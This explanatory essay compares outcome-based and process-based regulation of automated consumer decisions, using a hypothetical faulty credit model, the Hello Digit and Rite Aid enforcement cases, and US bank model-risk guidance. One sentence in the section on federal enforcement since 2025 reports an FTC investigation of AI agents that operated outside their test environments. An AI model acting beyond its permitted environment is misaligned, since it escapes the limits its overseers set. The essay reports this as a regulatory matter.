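# Regulating outcomes versus processes for automated decisions about consumers

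## Two ways to regulate an automated decision

An automated decision system is software whose output decides, or strongly shapes, how a firm treats a particular person. For example, a bank rejects a loan applicant after using a scoring model, a card company's fraud filter blocks a purchase, a chatbot tells a customer what refund to expect, or a shop's camera software flags a visitor, whom guards then stop at the door. *Consumer Welfare in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), from Consumer Reports, lists credit decisions, fraud detection, customer service and investment advice among the tasks for which American financial firms now use AI. In Consumer Reports' survey of 4,073 US adults in autumn 2025, 72 per cent believed financial companies were already using AI, and 57 per cent said current law did not adequately protect them from its risks.

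Governments regulate automated decisions in two broad ways. Under an outcome rule, a regulator or court judges a firm by the effect of its conduct on people and leaves the method to the firm. The US bans on unfair or deceptive acts or practices (UDAP) are outcome rules. Under a process rule, the firm must take certain steps in building, testing, documenting or explaining its system, such as having the model independently checked, commissioning a yearly audit, or telling refused applicants why. Most legal systems mix the two, and the public seems to want both. When Consumer Reports asked what would raise people's trust in a financial company's use of AI, 51 per cent chose independent audits and 50 per cent chose a simple way to dispute or appeal a decision.

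Process rules usually take effect before anyone is hurt, and outcome rules afterwards. But a regulator could also test a finished model's results before a lender uses it.

### A lender with a faulty model

Suppose 10,000 people apply to a lender for a personal loan in one year, and the lender, relying on its model, refuses 2,000 of them. The model treats a month without a pay deposit as a sign of lost income, so it gives low scores to seasonal workers, freelancers and others whose pay arrives irregularly. Because of this fault, the lender refuses 300 people who would have repaid. Each of them loses $400, for example in extra interest to a more expensive lender, for a total harm of $120,000.

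Has the lender broken the law? In the United States the answer depends on which of several tests a court applies.

Under the test that *Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025) sets out for lending algorithms, an act is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury, usually financial, that they could not reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. The 300 refusals could plausibly count as unfair. The applicants lost money, and they could hardly avoid a fault they knew nothing about. But the lender could argue that the benefits outweigh the injury, because the model as a whole may make credit cheaper for the 8,000 people it accepted. A court would then have to decide whether to weigh the benefits of the whole model or only those of the faulty part, which has none. Gillis and colleagues consider it largely unresolved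 how to weigh business benefits, and what counts as substantial injury and as reasonably avoidable when an algorithm makes the decision.

Under the FTC's 1983 test, restated in FTC (2016), a firm deceives when something it says, leaves out or does is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer on a material point, meaning one that would probably affect the consumer's choices. A wrong refusal does not by itself mislead anyone. But if the lender's website promised irregular earners a fair hearing, and people applied because of that promise, the lender would have a deception problem even if the model's errors were small. In consumer finance, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also bans "abusive" conduct, which includes taking unreasonable advantage of a customer's lack of understanding.

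Disparate impact comes from discrimination law. It concerns a neutral practice that falls harder on a protected group, and it needs no proof of intent. Gillis and colleagues describe three steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that the practice produces a disparate outcome for a protected group.
2. The lender shows a business justification for the practice.
3. The plaintiff shows that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same business interest.

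Suppose that 2,000 of the applicants belong to one ethnic minority, and that the lender refuses 700 of them, or 35 per cent, against 1,300 of the other 8,000, or about 16 per cent. That gap establishes the first step of a disparate impact claim. The lender replies that its model predicts default, which is a legitimate aim. The plaintiff then produces a model that uses twelve months of income instead of one. If 180 of the 300 wrongly refused people belong to the minority, the corrected model lowers the minority's refusal rate to 26 per cent and everyone else's to about 15 per cent, and the lender loses no good customers by adopting it. If the fault had instead affected all groups evenly, disparate impact would not apply, but unfairness still could.

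### Who enforces the tests

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the ban on unfair and deceptive practices across most of the economy under section 5 of the FTC Act. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) enforces the Dodd-Frank version against providers of consumer finance. Every state has a similar statute. Gillis and colleagues report that the typical state statute lets the attorney general seek injunctions and civil penalties, and that nearly all let consumers sue, although seven states exempt most lenders and creditors.

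Disparate impact in credit rests on two federal statutes, and its position has changed a great deal in 2026. The Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, and the Department of Housing and Urban Development is that Act's main enforcer. The CFPB is the main enforcer of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which covers all credit. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule effective 21 July, removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, which implements the Act. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B*, a critical account from the National Consumer Law Center, reports that Regulation B had recognised the test since 1977 and traces its removal to an executive order of April 2025. The regulation now states expressly that the Act does not provide for disparate impact liability, as the law firm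 Venable explains in *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The CFPB had already told Congress that it was looking instead for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. In August the FTC also stopped enforcing disparate impact claims, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the CFPB's rule on 29 October, the second such suit, according to their lawyers' press release, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). New Jersey, meanwhile, has adopted a disparate impact rule of its own. Lenders have sued to block it, arguing that it pushes them toward race-conscious choices, as reported in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026). For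 now, the federal agencies would treat the example as a question of unfairness or deception, or take no action, but a state might still bring the discrimination case.

### What each regulator can see

A process regulator visits the lender and reads the file on its model. The file contains a list of inputs; a description of the training data; a validation report, which is a critical check of whether the model is sound, performs as intended and stays within its limits; and an outcomes analysis, which compares the model's predictions with what then happened. An examiner might notice that only 2 per cent of the training data came from people with irregular pay, and could ask how the model scores them before the lender has refused anyone. But the file might also show no problems. If the model predicted that 4 per cent of the 8,000 accepted borrowers would default, and 4 per cent did, the outcomes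 analysis would count as a success.

An outcome regulator starts from the results, which here are 8,000 repayment histories, 2,000 refusals and a handful of complaints. She does not need to understand the model. But the results don't show whether the refused applicants would have repaid, which is the evidence she most needs. She therefore cannot tell the 300 good applicants among the 2,000 refusals from the other 1,700. When the lender makes the opposite mistake and lends to someone who defaults, the accounts show it within months.

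The applicants can offer little evidence, because each knows only about their own refusal, may believe it was deserved, and cannot see the other 299.

The lender knows little more about these mistakes than the regulator does. It would want the profit it loses on the 300 good customers, but its accounts don't show the loss. It could find out by lending to a random sample of the people its model rejects and seeing who repays, though this would lead to some extra defaults. It could also check whether rejected applicants who borrowed elsewhere repaid, but their loans will have had different terms, and the check would miss people who found no loan at all. A lender with no reason to suspect a fault has little reason to pay for either test.

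The gap in refusal rates between groups is one of the few signs of a fault that do not depend on repayment. It proves nothing by itself, since groups can differ in income or debt, but it shows investigators where to look. The federal retreat from disparate impact removes this first step, so fewer people have reason to examine the numbers in which the fault would appear. This practical drawback is separate from the argument about whether the doctrine is good law.

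### How large the penalty must be

An outcome rule works mainly by threat, so its strength depends on whether the lender expects to pay. Write *q* for the chance that someone detects the violation and makes the lender pay, *F* for the penalty and *h* for the harm. The deterrence condition is

*q* × *F* ≥ *h*

The chance of detection times the penalty must at least equal the harm, *h*, which is $120,000 in the example. If the lender were certain to be caught, a penalty of $120,000 would be enough. With a 5 per cent chance of detection, the penalty has to reach $2.4 million, twenty times the harm.

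Suppose the regulator only makes the lender refund the 300 applicants. With a 5 per cent chance of detection, the lender expects to pay $6,000. A check on how the model scores irregular earners might cost $30,000. The check would benefit society because it would prevent $120,000 of harm, but a lender that considers only the penalty saves money by skipping it. A penalty of $600,000 would be enough to justify the check. However, the regulator does not know what each precaution costs. If it sets the expected penalty equal to the whole harm, the lender has a financial reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

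A firm also cannot pay more than it has, which limits the effect of very large penalties. If the lender has $1 million in assets, a 5 per cent chance of losing everything is an expected loss of $50,000, well short of $120,000, and a larger fine would not increase it. The condition also assumes the lender knows it has something to fear. Here the lender does not know the fault exists, so the threat of a penalty can change its behaviour only by giving it a reason to look for faults.

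### Liability, rules and management

Economists and lawyers worked through most of this before anyone applied it to AI. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared making injurers pay after harm occurs with controlling their behaviour beforehand. He gave four factors for choosing between them: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm in full, whether the injurer might escape suit, and what each system costs to run.

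These factors point in different directions for the faulty lender. It knows its own customers and model better than any examiner does, which favours liability. It can probably pay $120,000, though a small start-up with a year or two of such errors might not be able to. It will very likely escape suit, which favours regulation. Running costs favour liability, because courts spend money only when someone sues, whereas examiners have to visit sound lenders as well as faulty ones. Shavell concluded that liability suits ordinary accidents and that direct regulation suits many hazards to health and the environment. A wrongful refusal is hard to classify because the harm to each victim is small, as in an ordinary accident, but the harm is also scattered and hard to trace, as with pollution.

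*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) describes a firm that spends *x* on care, which lowers the probability *p(x)* of an accident that does harm *h*. The socially optimal level of care minimises *x + p(x)h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. A firm that faces only liability minimises *x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*, where *q* is the chance of a suit and *y* is the firm's assets. It therefore takes too little care whenever *q* is below 1 or *y* is less than *h*.

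Regulation also fails in the model because the regulator cannot see how dangerous each firm is. It therefore sets a single standard, and the best single standard suits the average firm. Suppose half of lenders have faults that would cost applicants $20,000 and the other half have faults that would cost them $220,000. A standard fitted to the average, $120,000, makes the safer lenders take too much care and lets the riskier ones take too little.

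For this reason Shavell generally preferred to combine a standard with liability. The regulator can relax the standard a little because the riskier firms, fearing suit, will exceed it on their own. This works only if suit is likely enough. With a 75 per cent chance of suit, the riskier lender behaves as if the harm were $165,000 and does more than the standard requires. With a 10 per cent chance, it behaves as if the harm were $22,000, and the standard alone determines what it does. Refusals that go unobserved lower the chance of suit, *q*. On this model, the case for some process regulation is therefore strong for credit and weaker for harms that customers notice, such as a wrong charge on an account.

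Leaning that way has drawbacks. Kaminski, in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, a law review article on the spread of risk regulation to AI, points out that such regulation works best on problems that are easy to quantify, usually doesn't compensate injured people, and in its lighter forms lacks the feedback that lawsuits provide. An examiner who finds the lender's fault may get the model corrected, but the 300 applicants will still be $400 poorer.

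How precisely to write the law is a separate question. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules, whose content is set before people act, from standards, whose content is set afterwards, when a court or agency applies them. A speed limit is a rule, and "drive reasonably" is a standard. Rules cost more to write, but standards cost more to apply and to predict, so rules are cheaper overall when the same situation comes up often. Suppose a precise rule on credit models costs $5 million to write and $10,000 per case to apply, while a vague standard costs $500,000 to write and $100,000 per case to apply. The rule becomes cheaper after fifty cases.

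Kaplow's distinction between rules and standards is independent of the one between process and outcome. "Unfair" is a standard about outcomes, and "validate your model soundly" is a standard about process. A fixed cap on the gap in refusal rates would be a rule about outcomes. Some of firms' complaints about outcome law are really about vagueness, and a regulator could address them by defining the outcome more precisely.

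*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes three stages at which a government can regulate a firm. The government can dictate technology when the firm acts, set performance targets for its output, or require it at the planning stage to study its own risks and write its own controls. The paper calls this last approach management-based, and its leading example is food safety. US meat and poultry inspectors had relied on looking at carcasses and smelling them, which does not reveal microbes. Under rules issued in 1996, each plant has to identify the points in processing at which it can remove a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level, set its own limit for each point, monitor it, record the results and correct any failure.

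Coglianese and Lazer argue that performance targets work when the government can measure output cheaply, and that prescribed technology works when firms are similar and change slowly. The case for management-based rules is strongest where output is hard to measure and firms differ. Credit models fit that description rather well, because lenders' data and methods vary and harm is hard to detect among refused applicants. Coglianese and Lazer also find that firms often fail to look for improvements that would benefit both themselves and the public, because the expected gain does not cover the cost of searching. A duty to search can make firms, including the blind lender, look anyway. But they note that a firm may write a good plan and ignore it. One of their cases, a Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals, required firms to plan but not to carry out the plan.

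Industry voices tend to prefer regulation at the output stage. In *Regulations on AI in banking should focus on outcomes, not models*, Bonat, an executive of the AI company AI Squared, argues that regulators should check decisions against existing consumer law rather than regulate the algorithms, because detailed model rules raise costs and slow useful innovation. The cost argument is reasonable, but the article also recommends regular audits and bias testing and expects lenders to give clear reasons for refusals, all of which are process duties. It also relies on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to catch discrimination, but Regulation B, which implements the Act, no longer includes the effects test. This weakens the case for judging outcomes, which depends on the outcome law still in force.

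### Generality and opacity

People often say that newer AI is harder to regulate without distinguishing its generality from its opacity. Generality is how many uses a system has, and opacity is how little an inspection of the system reveals about what it will do. A credit scorecard with ten inputs and published weights is narrow and clear. A machine-learning credit model with hundreds of inputs is just as narrow but opaque. A spreadsheet program is general and clear. A large language model, which can answer customers' questions and summarise loan files, is general and opaque.

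Opacity makes it harder to regulate a model by reading its documentation. If the fault involving irregular pay comes from the interaction of several hundred inputs, the documents won't describe it, and Consumer Reports notes that even the company using such a system may not fully understand its logic. But regulators can still count the results of a narrow opaque model. The lender made 10,000 decisions of one type, and anyone with the records can compare them. Opacity on its own is therefore an argument for judging outcomes.

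General-purpose models also make outcomes harder to regulate. Imagine that the 300 injured people are spread evenly over forty tasks that one model performs for the firm, from answering billing questions to sorting complaints. Each task then has seven or eight victims and needs its own measure of harm. An outcome regulator who examines one task at a time may find nothing unusual in any of them. On Coglianese and Lazer's analysis, the expense of measuring output and the variety of uses are both reasons to make the firm manage its own risks, which is a process rule. Some process rules also work less well for general-purpose models, since nobody can validate a model for its intended use when the uses are not known in advance. A broad standard such as unfairness already covers unforeseen uses, provided that somebody notices the harm.

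So the case for outcome rules gets stronger as systems become more opaque, but the evidence those rules depend on gets weaker if the systems also become more general. For a system that is both, it may be workable to require the firm to measure what happens to people in each use and keep the figures for the regulator. This would be a process rule that produces evidence about outcomes. To comply, a lender would have to make some loans to people the model would refuse.

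## Unfair and deceptive practice cases: Hello Digit and Rite Aid

Nobody can see the lender's mistakes in the example above, but the victims in two actual cases noticed straight away. Banks charged Hello Digit's customers fees, and Rite Aid employees told shoppers to leave. The CFPB treated Hello Digit's conduct as deception, and the FTC treated Rite Aid's as unfairness. Both firms settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court tested the agencies' reasoning.

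### Hello Digit's overdraft promise

Hello Digit, a San Francisco company, ran an app for people who found it hard to save. Users paid $5 a month and gave the company access to their checking accounts. Its algorithm analysed each account, decided when and how much to withdraw, and moved the money to an account the company held for the user's benefit. If the algorithm took too much, the checking account could run short, and the user's bank would charge an overdraft fee.

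Hello Digit told users that its automated savings tool "never transfers more than you can afford" and gave them a "no overdraft guarantee". It promised to repay any overdraft fees the tool caused and not to keep the interest on users' savings. The CFPB found that these claims were false. The tool routinely caused overdrafts, and users complained daily. They had sent nearly 70,000 reimbursement requests since 2017, and the company often refused to pay. It also kept a significant amount of the interest.

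The Bureau put the share of users who had overdrafts at only 1 to 2 per cent, according to *CFPB Announces $2.7 Million Fine Against Consumer Budget-Management Fintech Company* (Goodman and Tilley, 2022). If the Bureau had called the tool unfair, the company could have pointed to the other 98 or 99 per cent, many of whom may have saved money they would otherwise have spent, and the Bureau would have had to weigh their gains against the losses. A deception claim doesn't require that weighing, since a promise of no overdrafts is false if overdrafts happen every day, and it would obviously matter to a customer choosing a savings app.

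For the same reason, the Bureau did not need to show how the algorithm worked. It could compare what the company had advertised with the fees users paid and the claims the company refused. The Bureau did learn that the algorithm relied on stale data and could not predict all relevant behaviour, and that the company knew overdrafts were frequent, according to the summary of the order in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses CFPB’s Focus on Tech Companies* (2022). But the test for deception does not depend on what the firm knew or why its product failed. The case would have been much the same if a neural network that nobody could interpret, or an employee guessing, had caused the overdrafts.

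The CFPB's order in *Hello Digit, LLC*, dated 10 August 2022, imposed a penalty of $2.7 million and required at least $68,145 in redress for users whose claims the company had refused. The redress is surprisingly small. At $35 a fee, a common charge at American banks then, it would cover about 1,950 refused claims, under 3 per cent of the requests for reimbursement. Because $68,145 is a minimum, the number of refusals may be higher.

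The penalty is about forty times the redress. Under the deterrence condition in the previous section, a total bill of $2.77 million would deter $68,145 of harm even if the company had only a 2.5 per cent chance of having to pay. The actual harm also included the interest the company kept and any fees that users never claimed, so deterrence would have required a higher chance of payment than 2.5 per cent.

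The order forbade false statements about the tool but set no limit on overdrafts. The company could comply by improving the algorithm or by dropping the promise. Rohit Chopra, then the Bureau's director, said regulators must hold companies to account for "faulty algorithms" as they do for faulty advertising, but the violation here was the faulty advertising. An app that overdrew one user in a hundred and said so clearly might still be unfair, but it would not be deceptive in this way. Goodman and Tilley add that the company had to submit a compliance plan for the Bureau's approval under a five-year decree, so even this simple case imposed some process duties.

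By then, the harm had gone on for about five years, counting from the first of the 70,000 requests. A duty to test the algorithm before launch might not have shortened that period by much. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB enters into consent order with fintech company* (2022) reports the Bureau's finding that Hello Digit knew from its inception that the algorithm had limits and that transfers routinely caused overdrafts. The company therefore already had the information a test would have produced when it made the promise.

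### Rite Aid's watchlist

Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain, used face recognition from 2012 to 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. When the FTC announced its case in December 2023, it said the system ran in hundreds of stores. Rite Aid (2023) described it as a pilot in "a limited number of stores" and said it "fundamentally" disagreed with the allegations about face recognition. According to the FTC's complaint, one person's image triggered alerts in over 130 stores during a single five-day period, a majority of the stores using the technology. The system was therefore probably in fewer than 280 stores at that time.

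The FTC (2023) described in its complaint how the system worked:

1. Employees added a suspect's picture to a database, often a frame from a security camera or a mobile phone photo. The company trained security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and the database grew to at least tens of thousands of people.
2. Cameras photographed customers as they entered or moved around a store, and the software compared each face with the database.
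3. The software gave each comparison a confidence score. If the score passed a threshold that Rite Aid had chosen with its vendors, the system sent an alert to employees' phones. The alert showed both pictures and an instruction, but generally not the score.
4. Employees decided whether the pictures matched and acted. For most people in the database the instruction was "Approach and Identify", which meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused.

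The errors described in the complaint are false positives, in which the system mistook an innocent customer for someone in the database. Employees recorded thousands of them between December 2019 and July 2020, though they recorded no outcome for about two thirds of alerts. The FTC found many more likely errors by comparing the places and times of alerts. In those eight months the system sent over 5,000 alerts to stores more than 100 miles from the one that had added the suspect. Over 2,000 alerts came so soon after an alert for the same person in a distant place that one individual could hardly have caused both. One picture that staff in the Bronx added in May 2020 triggered over 1,000 alerts by July, more than 99 per cent of them in or near Los Angeles. An investigator could find all of this from the alert records without examining the matching software.

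The errors affected some groups more than others. About 80 per cent of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60 per cent of the stores with face recognition were in areas where they were not. These figures imply that a store was about six times as likely to have the system if white people were not the largest group in its area. Alerts in mainly Black or Asian areas and alerts for people with typically feminine names were also significantly more likely to have low confidence scores, and low-scoring alerts were more often wrong.

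This evidence is indirect. Rite Aid never measured its error rates by race or sex, so the FTC used neighbourhoods and first names as substitutes. Individual incidents support the evidence but cannot establish a rate. In one, employees called the police on a Black woman after the system matched her to a picture they described as "a white lady with blonde hair". In another, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl, who was so distressed that her mother missed work.

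### Was it unfair?

Of the three elements of unfairness set out earlier, the facts fit the first two fairly well.

**Substantial injury.** Employees followed customers, searched them, accused them in front of family or co-workers, and sent some away without medicines they needed. Little of this was financial loss, the usual form of injury. The FTC relied on lost purchases, severe emotional distress, damage to reputation and the risk of wrongful arrest. It did not need to prove each incident, because likely injury is enough.

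Shoppers could not reasonably avoid the harm because Rite Aid did not tell them the cameras' purpose and instructed employees not to reveal it to customers or the media. An innocent person who resembled someone in the database had no way to find this out, and could be stopped again on the next visit.

The Rite Aid complaint has one sentence on whether benefits outweighed the harm, and it only asserts that they did not. A retailer could reply that less theft means lower prices and safer stores, and the FTC put no figure on either. The FTC hardly needed one, though, because it charged Rite Aid with using face recognition without taking reasonable steps to address the risks, rather than with using it at all. The only benefit to weigh against the harm is then what Rite Aid saved by not testing and not training, which is surely small.

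The same choice of description would settle the question left open in the lender example of whether a court should count the benefits of the whole model or only those of its faulty part. If the unfair practice is the missing precaution, the benefits of the whole model would not count. A court might not accept that description, and because Rite Aid settled, no court had to decide whether to.

### A charge about missing steps

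The framing also makes it hard to call this an outcome case. Most of the complaint's account of the technology concerns things Rite Aid failed to do. It did not ask its first vendor whether anyone had tested the software, and the contract disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification. It ran a pilot in a few stores without measuring false positives. When it changed vendors, it again received no evidence of accuracy. An internal presentation in favour of expanding the programme listed one risk, "[m]edia attention and customer acceptance".

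Rite Aid also broke its own rules. Its policy called for evenly lit, front-facing pictures with neutral expressions, but employees regularly added blurry ones, some taken at night. Staff were required to record the outcome of every alert, but they mostly did not. They were also supposed to call out a suspect's name before asking the person to leave, but by July 2020 most entries in the database had no name. An inspector who read only the company's policies might have been satisfied, because the written procedures were sensible.

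The Rite Aid charge resembles negligence, where a plaintiff has to show both harm and a lack of care. Without injured shoppers, or at least the likelihood of them, the missing steps would not have been unlawful, so the charge was not quite a process rule enforced after the fact. But injury alone might not have been enough either. If a retailer tested its system, trained its staff, tracked every alert and still stopped twenty innocent people a year, those people would be hurt just as Rite Aid's customers were, but the charge of failing to take reasonable steps would be much harder to make. Hello Digit's case did not depend on a lack of care, because the company would have broken its promise however carefully it had built the algorithm.

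The missing records probably also pushed the FTC towards this framing. A regulator judging outcomes would want to know what share of alerts was wrong, and Rite Aid could not have said, because it had not kept track. The FTC could much more easily prove that the company did not know how often its system failed.

### An order that became a programme

The FTC's *Decision and Order* bans Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores or online for five years. It gave the company 45 days to delete the pictures and any models or algorithms derived from them. Rite Aid must also run a monitoring programme for any other automated biometric security system, such as one that recognises voices or a person's walk, and for any face recognition it uses after the ban ends. The programme's main requirements match the failures in the complaint almost item by item.

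| What Rite Aid allegedly failed to do | What it must now do |
|---|---|
| Consider the risks to customers, including by race and sex | Write a risk assessment before using a system and every year after, covering who is likely to bear the errors |
| Test accuracy before use | Test before use and yearly, in conditions like those in the stores, and measure error rates overall and by group |
| Keep out poor images | Write and enforce image standards, and review the database at least monthly |
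| Train and supervise employees | Train operators yearly, including on how people tend to trust a machine's answer |
| Track errors after launch | Record for every alert whether it was wrong and what employees did |

Some of the duties are very specific and include numbers that do not appear in consumer law's short ban on unfair practices. In its monthly review, Rite Aid must remove any sample linked to two or more wrong results. This rule would have caught the Bronx picture, for which employees recorded only bad matches. Rite Aid must also tell people when it adds them to a database and when it acts against them because of a match, unless safety prevents it. It must confirm receipt of a complaint within seven days and answer it within thirty more.

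One duty in the programme does concern results. Rite Aid must stop using a system if it lacks reliable scientific evidence that the outputs are likely to be accurate, or if it has reason to believe that errors risk substantial harm and it cannot promptly remove the risk. The programme's other steps serve partly to supply evidence for this decision. The order does not specify how accurate the outputs must be, so much still depends on the company's judgment and the FTC's willingness to challenge it.

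Only Rite Aid has to obey the order, but other companies can use it as a guide. One supporter quoted in Bloomberg Law's *FTC’s Rite Aid Action Puts AI Facial Recognition Users on Notice* (2023) wanted industry to treat it as "a baseline" for an algorithmic fairness programme. A retailer that follows the order has a good argument that its steps are reasonable. If cautious firms copy the order, an agency with a broad standard about outcomes can end up with something like a process rule.

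Rite Aid's own history gives reason to doubt how well such orders work. The company had been under an FTC order since 2010 that required a data security programme, checks on its vendors and an outside assessment every two years. In 2023 the FTC alleged that Rite Aid had violated that order since at least 2017, for example by often assessing vendors by phone and keeping no record. One outside assessor told Rite Aid by January 2020 that it was not reassessing vendors consistently, and another reported the same problem by January 2022. The process rule therefore detected the failure but did not correct it, at least until the FTC took action again.

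The FTC's action also came too late to protect the shoppers. The system had run for at least seven years, and according to the FTC, Rite Aid stopped using it only after learning that press coverage was imminent. The FTC filed its complaint more than three years later. It sought an injunction and announced no payment to the people whom staff had wrongly accused. Rite Aid had filed for bankruptcy two months before the complaint, so its situation was close to the case in Shavell's model where a firm's limited assets weaken the deterrent effect of having to pay for harm.

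### Federal enforcement since January 2025

The FTC has since become more reluctant to act on likely harm. The main evidence is its treatment of Rytr, which sells AI writing tools. In 2024 the agency obtained an order against Rytr because one feature generated testimonials and reviews that users could post as if real customers had written them. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the chair, dissented. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Ferguson argued that unfairness requires proof of substantial, unavoidable injury, and that a developer should not be liable just because others could misuse a tool with many uses.

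On 22 December 2025 the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, concluding that the alleged facts did not violate section 5 and that the order burdened innovation without benefiting consumers (Inside Privacy, *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*). This was the agency's first action under the July 2025 AI Action Plan, which told it to review existing orders for such burdens. Only two of the FTC's five seats were filled at the time, both by Republicans (Broadband Breakfast, *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr*, 2025). The law firm Hogan Lovells took the decision as a sign that the agency will want evidence of consumer harm before it alleges unfairness (*In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*).

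Rytr's tool made no decisions about consumers, and the objection to the Rytr order would not obviously protect Rite Aid, which ran its system itself and had thousands of recorded errors and complaints about specific incidents. The Rytr decision matters more for a firm like Rite Aid whose victims have not complained yet. An agency complaint that lists missing tests and can point only to likely injury would probably meet more resistance now, even though the statute still covers practices that are "likely to cause" injury. That would reward a firm for not keeping records that would show the harm.

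Deception cases have continued. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 over false claims about an "active listening" marketing service that they said used AI. The case concerned the firms' claims about AI, not a decision that AI made about anyone. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* describes the agency's proposed policy statement on AI accuracy, which also relies on the ban on deceptive practices.

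On 28 October 2026, the FTC ordered nine airlines, ride-sharing firms and food-delivery firms to hand over information about personalised pricing and pay (FTC, 2026). The orders are part of a study and do not accuse any firm of breaking the law. The study may still be useful because a customer who pays a higher personalised price usually cannot see what others paid, and so has little basis for a complaint.

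Ferguson has taken a firmer line on AI agents, systems that take actions as well as produce text. At a Reuters event in September 2026 he argued that a company is responsible for what its tools do and that existing law should come before new rules. Zweifel-Keegan also reports an FTC investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI evaluator METR over agents that operated outside their test environments. Ferguson rejects detailed European-style compliance duties, but he also said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan concludes that firms will in practice need logs of who authorised a task, what the agent had permission to do and which limits applied. If so, a chair who prefers to judge conduct is pushing firms to adopt a process that no rule explicitly requires.

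The CFPB's clearest move on automated decisions in this period was a rule that removed the effects test for credit discrimination from Regulation B. The ban on deceptive conduct that the Bureau applied to Hello Digit is in the Dodd-Frank Act and remains in force, but it protects consumers only if the Bureau or a state enforces it.

### Slow cases and old laws

Critics of this approach object that it is slow and that firms cannot predict it. The two cases support the complaint about speed. Hello Digit's users waited about five years for enforcement, and Rite Aid's first wrongly accused customers may have waited eleven. Some of that delay is unavoidable because regulators must wait for harm to occur, find it and build a case.

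The complaint about predictability has some force too. A pharmacy chain installing face recognition in 2012 could not have looked up which steps the FTC would consider reasonable, and the detailed list appeared only with the 2023 order. Rytr is a more awkward example for defenders of the method. The agency applied the same statute to the same alleged facts twice and reached opposite answers within about a year. The commission's membership and the White House's policy had changed in between.

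The FTC could reduce the uncertainty by announcing general rules in advance, but its history makes that risky. In 1978 it proposed limits on television advertising of sugary foods to children. A *Washington Post* editorial mocked the agency as a would-be "national nanny", and Congress cut back its powers (Techdirt, *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, 2026). Enforcing one case at a time attracts less opposition but gives firms less guidance.

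One argument for a general ban on unfair and deceptive conduct is that it doesn't describe particular failures, so lawmakers don't need to know the technology in advance. The CFPB could act against Hello Digit without a rule on savings algorithms, and the FTC could act against Rite Aid without a rule on face recognition. Someone writing specific rules in 2012 would have had to guess which technology shops would buy and how it would fail. They probably wouldn't have thought to prohibit alerts for the same shoplifter in New York and Los Angeles on the same day.

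I find the reply convincing about what the law covers, but much less convincing about what the agency can find out. Hello Digit's users could see the overdraft fee on their statements, and Rite Aid's customers knew they had been thrown out, even if they did not know why. Applicants whom a lender wrongly refuses get no such signal. Even in Rite Aid's case, the FTC relied heavily on records the company happened to have. Rite Aid's first system had no way to log what happened after an alert. Nearly all the error counts in the complaint come from the last eight months of an eight-year programme, when new software let employees mark an alert as a "Bad Match".

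## Bank model-risk guidance in the United States, 2011 to 2026

No rule required Rite Aid to measure how often its cameras picked out the wrong person, and for most of eight years it did not. American banks had much fuller instructions. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, told them how to build, check and document the models behind their decisions. Their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) is called SR 11-7 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2011-12 at the OCC. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the third federal bank supervisor, adopted it in 2017. In April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with shorter, looser guidance.

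The 2011 guidance dealt almost entirely with process. It set no maximum default, error or refusal rate. Each bank set its own thresholds, and supervisors looked at whether the bank had checked its models properly.

### A credit score under the 2011 guidance

The agencies defined a model broadly as a quantitative method that turns input data into estimates, including methods that rely partly on expert judgment. They said trouble could come from errors in a model or from using a sound model for a purpose it did not suit.

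Suppose the lender that wrongly refused 300 people is a national bank. Its model is a conventional credit score that adds up points for a dozen inputs, such as income, debts and missed payments, and converts the total into a predicted chance of default within twelve months. The bank refuses anyone whose chance is above 15 per cent. As before, the model treats a month without a pay deposit as a sign of lost income.

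The bank first enters the model in its inventory. The entry records what the model is for, its inputs and outputs, who is responsible for it, any limits on its use, and the dates of past and planned validations. This record guards against misuse. For example, if the credit-card department starts using the score to set card limits, the inventory will show that nobody has tested it for that purpose.

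After the developers finish a model, a validator reviews it. The Federal Reserve and OCC called this "effective challenge", meaning "critical analysis by objective, informed parties", and said it depends on incentives, competence and influence. So the validator should not have built the model or stand to gain from its approval. She should know both statistics and consumer lending, and have enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. If she finds serious deficiencies, the bank should stop using the model or tightly restrict its use until it has fixed them.

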